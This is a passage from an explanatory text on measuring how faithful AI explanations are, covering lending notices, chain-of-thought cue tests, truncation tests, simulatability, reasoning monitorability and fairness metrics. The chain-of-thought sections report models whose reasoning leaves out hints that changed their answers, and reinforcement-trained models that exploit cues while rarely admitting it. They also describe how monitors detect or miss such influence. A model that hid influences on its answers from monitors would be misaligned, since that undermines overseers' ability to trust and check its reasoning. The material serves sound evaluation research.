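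The other rival view is that researchers have different concepts of faithfulness, much as people have different concepts of fairness. One person may think an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's internal computation. Another may require only that it correctly describe how the output responds to changes in the input. If two networks gave identical outputs for every possible application but computed them differently, an explanation could be faithful to both in the second sense but to only one in the first.

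Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share one standard, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This reply is weaker, because their framework includes only metrics that use that standard. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test that looks inside the network. They also argue that an explanation alone doesn't determine what is being claimed, but this shows only that the requirement is incomplete, not that everyone has the same requirement in mind. Their account therefore seems right for the metrics they cover, and they limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales.

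### Refusal notices in American lending

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to *adverse action notices*, which American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Like the European rules on automated decisions, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an explanation, and the notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. In 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

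The official commentary on the rules requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice needs no numbers. The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their method has four steps:

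1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, averaging over all orders as SHAP does.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, when the number of reasons is fixed, this measure ranks notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the law and the purpose of the notices support the choices in it.

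#### The reference profile

Suppose an applicant earns £40,000, borderline approved applicants earn about £38,000, and a very strong applicant earns £60,000. The first applicant's income looks like a weakness compared with the strong applicant's, but not compared with the borderline applicants'. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their method with a strong profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature, though the method also allows a borderline one.

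Shanklin and colleagues favour a borderline profile because the notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval. One of the two example methods in the official commentary supports them by comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The law therefore seems to permit a borderline profile without requiring it, and the stronger argument for it is the notice's purpose of helping applicants see where they fell short.

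#### Factors that act together

The law says even less about how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the application. (The points are on a logarithmic scale of the odds of default.)

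| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo method | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent enquiries. Suppose the applicant missed approval by 3.5 points and the lender's record of their credit use was wrong. Correcting that record would have got them the loan, but the notice would give them no reason to check it. Correcting either listed factor alone would not have been enough.

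Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time would solve this problem, but the notice might then mention neither of two factors that trigger the same penalty, as with the two missed-payment records in the toy model. The Wells Fargo method would at least divide the penalty between them.

The purposes of the notice don't settle the choice either. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders reveal the basis of their decisions, and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. Dividing responsibility for the whole score may suit the first purpose, while measuring the effect of a correction is more relevant to the second. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and a lender that uses the Wells Fargo method would still have to justify this part of it.

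### How to choose a metric

Their three choices can be turned into a procedure for a bank or an auditor. It is best to follow the procedure before scoring any explanations, so that nobody can pick a metric because it makes a favourite method look good.

1. **State the claim.** Write down what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader, as a sentence that could be false. "Debt was a factor" is too vague. The table below matches more definite claims with suitable tests.

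| Claim | Test to start with |
|---|---|
| The score depended on these features | Comprehensiveness |
| These features were enough to produce the score | Sufficiency |
| These numbers predict how the score will change | Infidelity |
| The features are in order of importance | Deletion curve |
| Changing this feature would have reversed the decision | Make the change and see whether the decision is reversed |

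2. **State the alternatives.** Decide which other applications the claim must hold for. This means choosing a reference profile, deciding which features may change together and ruling out combinations that no real applicant could have. If the claim is about one correction to the applicant's record, the test should change only that part of it.

3. **Decide what counts as success.** A substantial fall in the refusal score may not be enough for approval, as with the debt in the toy model. If applicants will use the explanation as advice, only a change that gets them approved should count.

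4. **Decide how to combine the results.** An average may be enough for comparing two explanation methods. A lender owes accurate reasons to every refused applicant, so it should also report how many individual notices fail the test.

5. **Test the metric.** Score some random explanations, and some explanations of a simple model whose workings are known. Then repeat the test with another reasonable replacement value. If the ranking of methods changes, the bank should either find a reason for preferring one value or report that the test can't separate the methods.

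## How are explanations from language models scored?

The faithfulness measures described so far need an explanation that names features or assigns them numbers, so that a tester can remove those features and run the model again. The letter a language model writes to a refused applicant may be too vague for this. If it calls the applicant's income "modest relative to their debt", it is unclear which change to the application would prove the letter wrong.

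Scoring explanations is harder still when the language model also makes the decision, because it can produce a convincing reason for almost any answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had a model argue for and against answers to common-sense questions, and asked people to rate how plausible the answers were from 1 to 5. Arguments for a wrong answer raised that answer's average rating by almost half a point, and arguments against a right answer lowered that answer's rating by more than a full point. A tester therefore learns little from asking people whether an explanation sounds right.

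*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one run is weak evidence about either. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate, in which case the test has changed the behaviour being explained.

Many researchers treat such text as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

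### Adding a cue

One test plants a reason in the prompt and checks whether the model admits to using it. Suppose a model correctly answers "Rome" when asked which of four cities is furthest north. The tester then asks again with a cue added:

> A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Which of these cities is furthest north? (A) Madrid (B) Rome (C) New York (D) Naples

This time the model writes that New York has much colder winters than the Mediterranean cities, so it must be further north, and answers C. The professor probably changed the answer, but the reasoning doesn't mention the professor. The full test has four steps:

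1. Ask many questions without a cue and record the answers.
2. Ask them again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the cue.

cue-mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all switched answers

If 100 of 500 answers switch and 30 of those 100 mention the professor, the rate is 30%, because the 400 unchanged answers don't count. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their answer in 67–76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases too.

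The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues. They compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the feature influenced the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Young (2026) summarises the design and results in *Lie to Me*. The researchers added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The cues included a suggested answer, a visual pattern, metadata that gave away the answer, and information presented as improperly obtained. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and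 DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit cues more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The cue-mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models mentioned a suggested answer 53.9% of the time but a cue that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, so a model's overall rate depends partly on which cues the tester chose.

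The result also depends on what the classifier counts as a mention. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. On cues that suggested an answer, two of them agreed barely more often than chance. For example, a model may name the professor only to check its finished answer against the professor's, and one classifier might count that as a mention while another does not.

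The result changes again if the tester reads only the final answer. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases, the acknowledgement appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. They may instead be leaving it out to keep the answer short, but either way, a user who sees only the answer misses it.

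The newest models create a different problem because they follow such cues less often. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used the cues much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If only five answers in 500 switch, the cue-mention rate is based on too few cases to mean much. Anthropic later wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post that quotes Anthropic argues that cue-based tests still mostly work, and OpenAI still used cues in its 2026 tests.

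### Shortening or altering the reasoning

A model may write out its reasoning after its answer is, in effect, already fixed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the model for an immediate answer. Suppose a chain of thought has four sentences, and the model gives its original answer 40% of the time with none of them, 50% with one, 70% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. When these percentages are plotted against the share of the reasoning kept, the area under the curve is 0.70, so the score, which is the area over the curve, is 0.30. The score would be 0 if the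 model always gave the same answer however little reasoning it had. A higher score means that the answer depends more on the text.

In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model switched its answer to 4.67%, which shows that the reasoning affected that answer.

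The table shows the area over the curve for both tests, and how much the reasoning improved accuracy.

| Questions | Truncation | Added mistake | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
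| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The model already answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly without any reasoning, so it rarely needed the reasoning text. On algebra, the full reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time. But on the logic questions, its answers depended heavily on the reasoning even though the reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways the text could be misleading. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the model was using the extra space for calculations it didn't write down, but accuracy did not improve. They also reworded the reasoning to check whether the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss, and the model did about as well as before.

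These tests measure whether the text affects the answer, not whether the text is accurate. If a model had already computed that Rome was the furthest north before writing its explanation, it could still accurately list the latitudes it had used, but its score would be 0. The model that chose New York might get a high score because its answer depended completely on its sentence about cold winters, even though that sentence leaves out the professor.

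Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models relied less on their reasoning in most of the tasks studied. This finding probably matters more now. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a large increase in the tasks that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete without writing any reasoning. A low truncation score would be unsurprising on those tasks.

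### Predicting the next answer

A third approach takes the counterfactual simulation test that Hase and Bansal used on simpler models and applies it to free-text explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the same model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers. Chen and colleagues measured how often readers' expectations were correct and found that the models' explanations scored poorly. The scores were unrelated to how plausible the explanations seemed.

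Like Hase and Bansal, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, credit explanations only with the accuracy they add. They divide it by the largest possible improvement, which gives a *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanations and 79% with them, their accuracy rises by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every answer predictable, and a negative gain means they misled readers overall.

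Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. A typical question described a patient and asked whether they had heart disease. The second case in each pair was a real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as the readers. Explanations from all 18 models helped the readers, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes.

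Still, all five readers made the wrong prediction for 6–15% of explanations from the ten models with published figures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, which no reader could have predicted from the stated principle.

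Some of the shortfall comes from the models' inconsistency. Qwen3-32B's answers varied between runs, so even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 0.78. The actual gain was 0.36, so this randomness accounts for about a third of the distance from a perfect score.

It is less clear that the gain measures self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This reduced readers' gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the substitutes still produced about 90% of the gain, which suggests that most of it came from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

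The size of the gain also depends on the reader and the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations from older models on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised a weaker reader model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average but a stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger model already predicted more answers without help. The kind of altered question that produced the largest gain also varied by reader. Explanations also helped people predict answers to altered versions of 50 questions. Reasoning written before the answer helped the two reader models no more than a justification written afterwards.

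The test suits yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, better than long answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader could then predict that a summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics would mention the ceremony, but could not predict the exact wording, so the tester has to score predictions about the content instead.

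### What does an unmentioned cue prove?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test counts incomplete explanations as false. A model does an enormous number of calculations to reach an answer, and a few sentences must leave most of them out. They ran the cue test on three small models, and at least 80% of the switched answers failed it. When they replaced the reasoning in those failed cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it didn't mention the cue.

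They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the cue. If *n* samples switched to the cued answer and *c* of them mentioned the cue, then:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model scored almost 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 0.5. The models never mentioned hidden metadata or visual marks, however many samples the researchers took. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions are a matter of selection, at least when the cue is a professor's opinion.

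This measure is generous, though. If only 10 of 100 switched samples mention the professor, faithful@1 is 10% but faithful@16 is 84%. Someone who reads one explanation still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the professor. Lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain these omissions, since the Anthropic study found that reasoning that left out the cue was longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

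Both sides are partly right about the example of the four cities. The sentence about cold winters may have led the model to New York, so it would be wrong to call the reasoning irrelevant. But the reader still doesn't learn that the professor's opinion prompted that argument. Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination might care only about the influence that was left out.

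In August 2025, the evaluation organisation METR tested whether reasoning can reveal a model's behaviour even if it is an imperfect explanation. It gave models questions that they could hardly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the clue had been used. This fits the earlier results, because a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. The finding supports reading the reasoning to catch complicated behaviour, but is much less reassuring about simple influences such as a suggested answer or an applicant's postcode.

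### Measuring monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a reader can detect a particular property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The reader is usually another language model, called the monitor. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a later version. The tests ask three kinds of question:

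- **Intervention:** Did a change that the tester made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- **Process:** Which steps did the model take, for example which theorem did it use?
- **Outcome:** Does the output have some property that the tester can check, such as code that cheats on its task?

The score, g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

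Suppose a hint influenced 100 answers and left another 100 unaffected. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer or none scores 0, even when influenced answers are so rare that flagging none is nearly always right. Guessing by coin toss scores 0.25.

The monitor sees only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final outputs, or all of these. Comparing the results shows how much the reasoning helps the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs, and longer reasoning generally led to higher scores.

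GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and the gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. The gap persisted in a test of health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. But Astra's final answers mentioned using the opinion more often than Sol's did. In Young's study, the acknowledgement was usually in the reasoning and missing from the answer, so testers can't assume that the same one of the two will always disclose more.

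Some differences in these scores come from the monitor's mistakes or from small numbers of cases. In one test, Astra's higher score on actions alone was mostly due to two cases that the monitor missed for Sol. In another, the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest work as cheating. OpenAI leaves out results from intervention tests in which fewer than 10% of problems show an effect, and from other tests with fewer than three positive cases. Even with three cases, missing one lowers the true positive rate by 33 percentage points.

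Monitorability also depends on more than the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the value of seeing the reasoning varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether the reader could see the prompt. It also cites MonitorBench, a set of tests in which monitorability was lower when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when a condition shaped the intermediate steps. This agrees with METR's result.

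For these reasons, scores from different companies can't be compared directly. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026. All three reported how well monitors detected harmful behaviour and how much the reasoning helped, but they used different tasks, conditions and measures. None published a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic scored unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits and found some in every model, but less in more powerful ones. Google DeepMind rated how easily a person could follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4, which measures readability rather than truth. Davies and Bearman recommend reporting cue tests, tests that alter the reasoning and tests that reword it, because none of these detects every kind of failure.

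### Scoring descriptions of a model's internals

Researchers also write their own explanations of what individual parts of a language model do. These need different tests because they describe the calculation inside the model as well as its output.

The smallest such part is a neuron, which produces a number, its activity, for each word the model reads. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced an automatic way to describe neurons. One language model writes a short description of a neuron from texts marked with its activity. A second model uses only this description to predict the neuron's activity for each word of other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

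Suppose a neuron has an activity of 10 for "owes" and 0 for every other word in "The bank says she owes money". Given the description "words about money", the second model might predict 10 for "bank", "owes" and "money", and 0 for the rest. The correlation would then be only 0.45, because the description is too broad. "Forms of the verb *owe*" would score 1 on this sentence. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the main processing layers of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

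The choice of texts affects the score. If every text is about debt, nobody will discover that the neuron also responds to words about football. Even an explanation with a perfect score describes only when the neuron is active, not how it affects the model's answer. A tester can find that out only by changing the neuron's activity and running the model.

Circuits, the small sets of connected parts that carry out a task, are tested in that way. Where Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit within an error limit, other researchers propose a circuit first, disable everything outside it and measure how much of the performance remains:

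performance kept = (circuit − everything disabled) / (whole model − everything disabled)

A common task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Performance is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If this preference is 4.0 for the whole model, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 with everything disabled, the circuit keeps 2.8 of the 3.5 points above the disabled score, or 80%. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues used a slightly simpler formula and reported 87% for the circuit they found in a small version of GPT-2.

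The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits. It uses each method to find circuits of many sizes and plots each circuit's performance as a fraction of the whole model's. One score is the area under this curve, which is larger when small circuits keep most of the performance. The other is the distance between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuits perform more like the whole model. The two scores can disagree because a circuit sometimes outperforms the whole model, when the disabled parts made the right answer less likely. This improves the first score but worsens the second, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

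The benchmark's tasks are mostly short questions with a single right answer, such as simple arithmetic, so a method that does best on them may not work on a long chain of thought or a loan decision. Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. The score also depends on how the tester disables the parts of the model outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the same circuit can get quite different scores depending on whether those parts are set to zero, to their average activity or to their activity on a different sentence. Removing features from an input raises the same problem.

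A high score means the circuit is enough to do the task when the rest of the model is disabled. If two parts can each do the same job, as with the two records of missed payments in the toy model, the circuit may include only one of them and still perform as well as the full model. The score also doesn't measure whether the researchers have correctly described what each part does. To test that, they have to use the description to predict a new result, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuit for counting brackets.

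## How is the fairness of decisions measured, and can explanations reveal unfairness?

Researchers usually measure a model's fairness by comparing outcomes across groups, such as men and women, rather than by examining explanations. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that treats these groups unequally. It may help show where a difference in outcomes comes from, but it can also fail to reveal the difference at all.

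### Comparing groups

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and suppose it somehow knows what every applicant would do with a loan. In group 1, 500 people would default, a *base rate* of 50%. In group 2, 200 people would, a base rate of 20%. The model makes these decisions:

| Applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would default | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, would repay | 100 | 40 |
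| Approved, would default | 100 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 760 |

The main measures of group fairness each compare one statistic across the groups:

| Statistic | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | approved / all applicants | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | refused who would repay / all who would repay | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate | approved who would default / all who would default | 20% | 20% |
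| Precision | refused who would default / all refused | 80% | 80% |

*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, write the gap as |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|, where ŷ = 1 means approval and s is the group. Here the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that predicted defaults perfectly would have the same gap, since it would approve 50% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. Anyone who insists on statistical parity must therefore think the base rates are unjust or badly measured, or that equal access matters more than accuracy.

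*Equalised odds* requires both the false positive rate and the miss rate to match across groups. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people who deserve the good outcome, here those who would repay. The model fails both because it refuses good borrowers four times as often in group 1 as in group 2.

*Predictive parity* requires equal precision, which here means that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted. The model meets this requirement, but 20% of the people it approves in group 1 will default, against 5% in group 2. For risk scores, the corresponding requirement is *calibration within groups*, which means that in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk should default.

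A real bank can calculate approval rates from its own files if it knows each applicant's group. For the other three statistics, it has to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, or lend to some people the model would refuse.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

No improvement to the model could equalise the false positive rates while leaving the precision, the miss rates and the base rates as they are. If p is a group's base rate, then:

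false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and it can be derived by counting borrowers. The defaulters the model correctly flags make up p × (1 − miss rate) of the group. At 80% precision, the model wrongly refuses one good borrower for every four defaulters it flags, which is the ratio in the middle of the formula. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that is wrongly refused. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who would repay, gives the proportion of good borrowers the model refuses.

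This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group 2. Only the base rate differs between the two calculations, so it accounts for the whole gap.

The bank can still choose which statistic to leave unequal. It could lower group 1's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision, but it would then catch only 100 of the 500 defaulters, raising the miss rate from 20% to 80%. Or it could look for a better model for group 1 that still catches 400 defaulters but wrongly refuses only 25 good borrowers. Precision in group 1 would then be 94%, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of default there than in group 2.

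Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers in both groups. Call the two averages y and x. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

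p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose defaulters get an average score of 70% in both groups. Repayers must then average 30% in group 1 and 7.5% in group 2. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with defaulters scoring 100% and repayers 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

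Yes-or-no decisions allow one more exception, though few lenders will have a model that qualifies. A model that never refuses a good borrower has 100% precision and no false positives in either group, even if it misses some defaulters.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict rearrests. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the scores given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and checked who was arrested again within two years.

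| Statistic | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica called the COMPAS program biased because Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the label meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people with the label in each group were arrested again.

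Both sides' figures were correct, but they used different measures of fairness. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge needs to know how likely a defendant with a given label is to reoffend.

The identity shows how much of the gap was unavoidable under Northpointe's preferred measure. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for Black ones, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5%. The different base rates alone would have produced a gap of 17 points, so they don't account for all of the actual 21-point gap.

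The base rates may also be unreliable, because they are based on arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same behaviour, policing explains part of the difference in base rates, and this error affects every statistic in the table.

### Fairness to individuals

Group statistics can look equal while particular people fare badly. A bank could match approval rates by approving the best applicants in one group and random applicants in the other. *Individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to get similar treatment:

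|P(approve a) − P(approve b)| ≤ d(a, b)

Here d(a, b) measures how much applicants a and b differ in ways that matter for the loan. Choosing d is difficult because someone has to decide whether two people with the same income but different occupations are alike.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have got the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Changing only the person's recorded sex is not enough to test this, because a woman who works as a nurse might have had a different job and salary had she been born male. The test therefore needs a causal model of how sex affects the other features, and analysts who use different causal models can disagree about whether the same decisions are fair.

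### Looking for unfairness in an explanation

Explanations are most useful for finding *direct* discrimination, where the model itself uses a protected attribute such as sex. An auditor can check a feature attribution, which may show that being female lowered an applicant's estimated chance of repayment by 6 points. The auditor can also change "female" to "male" on the application, leave everything else the same, and see whether a refusal becomes an approval. The second method is more reliable because it tests the model's decision directly and doesn't depend on how an attribution method divides a prediction among the features.

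Finding that a model ignores a protected attribute, such as sex, is much weaker evidence about its fairness than finding that it uses one. Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant in certain occupations and refuses everyone else. If 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants work in those occupations, the bank approves men at twice the rate of women. But the model does not use sex, so SHAP gives sex an attribution of exactly zero for every applicant, and changing an applicant's recorded sex never alters the decision. Occupation is acting as a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. COMPAS was similar in one respect, because race was not among its inputs and so could not have appeared in any attribution.

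Reading individual explanations wouldn't expose the problem, because a woman and a man who were refused would both be told, truthfully, that the reason was their occupation. The gap between women and men appears only when someone compares their refusal rates.

Once a gap in approval rates is known, attributions can help show which features contribute to it. *Beyond XAI* (2023) describes using SHAP values to divide such a gap among the features. With equal numbers of men and women, the average approval rate here is 45%. SHAP gives occupation +55 points for each approved applicant and −45 for each refused one. These values average +15 points for men and −15 for women, so occupation accounts for all 30 points of the gap. The bank then knows to examine occupation, but it needs evidence about who repays to determine whether occupation is a sound guide to repayment or a stand-in for sex.

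*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to include proxies in the test. Its method sorts the features into legitimate qualifications and proxies for protected attributes, then changes the proxies and checks whether the hiring decision changes. This distinction mattered in the evaluation because the size of the attributions alone failed to identify the decisions that had been changed. The auditor makes much of the judgment about fairness when listing the proxies. On the bank's model, for example, the method would catch the use of occupation only if the auditor had already listed occupation as a proxy.

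A non-zero attribution for sex shows that the model uses sex, but not which group ends up worse off, since other features may have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Dimanov and others that found limits to defining fairness by the importance of a sensitive feature.

According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explanations added to a model after training cannot reliably certify that the model is fair when the auditor sees only its inputs and outputs. Explanations can also be made to look fair when the model is not. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) accounts for a model owner who tries to make unfairness harder to detect.

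An auditor can estimate the size of a gap directly from a sample of decisions. With 100 men and 100 women, the estimate for the occupation model would have a margin of error of about 13 points, small enough to show that a 30-point gap is real. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about 4 points.

### Large claims and small experiments

Many researchers have expected more from explanations than this. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes from its review of the literature that explainability "strongly supports" fairness. Policy documents often link the two as well. *Beyond XAI* reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that discuss explainability also discuss fairness.

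In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and found seven typical claims about how explanations promote fairness. The claims were often vague, did not specify which kind of fairness they meant, or overstated what explanation methods can do. Deck and colleagues recommend treating explanations as one tool among many. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) similarly accepts that explanations can in principle uncover direct discrimination, but notes that they cannot address issues such as who framed the problem or where the data came from. For example, a bank could explain its model well and still choose to offer its cheapest loans only in rich districts.

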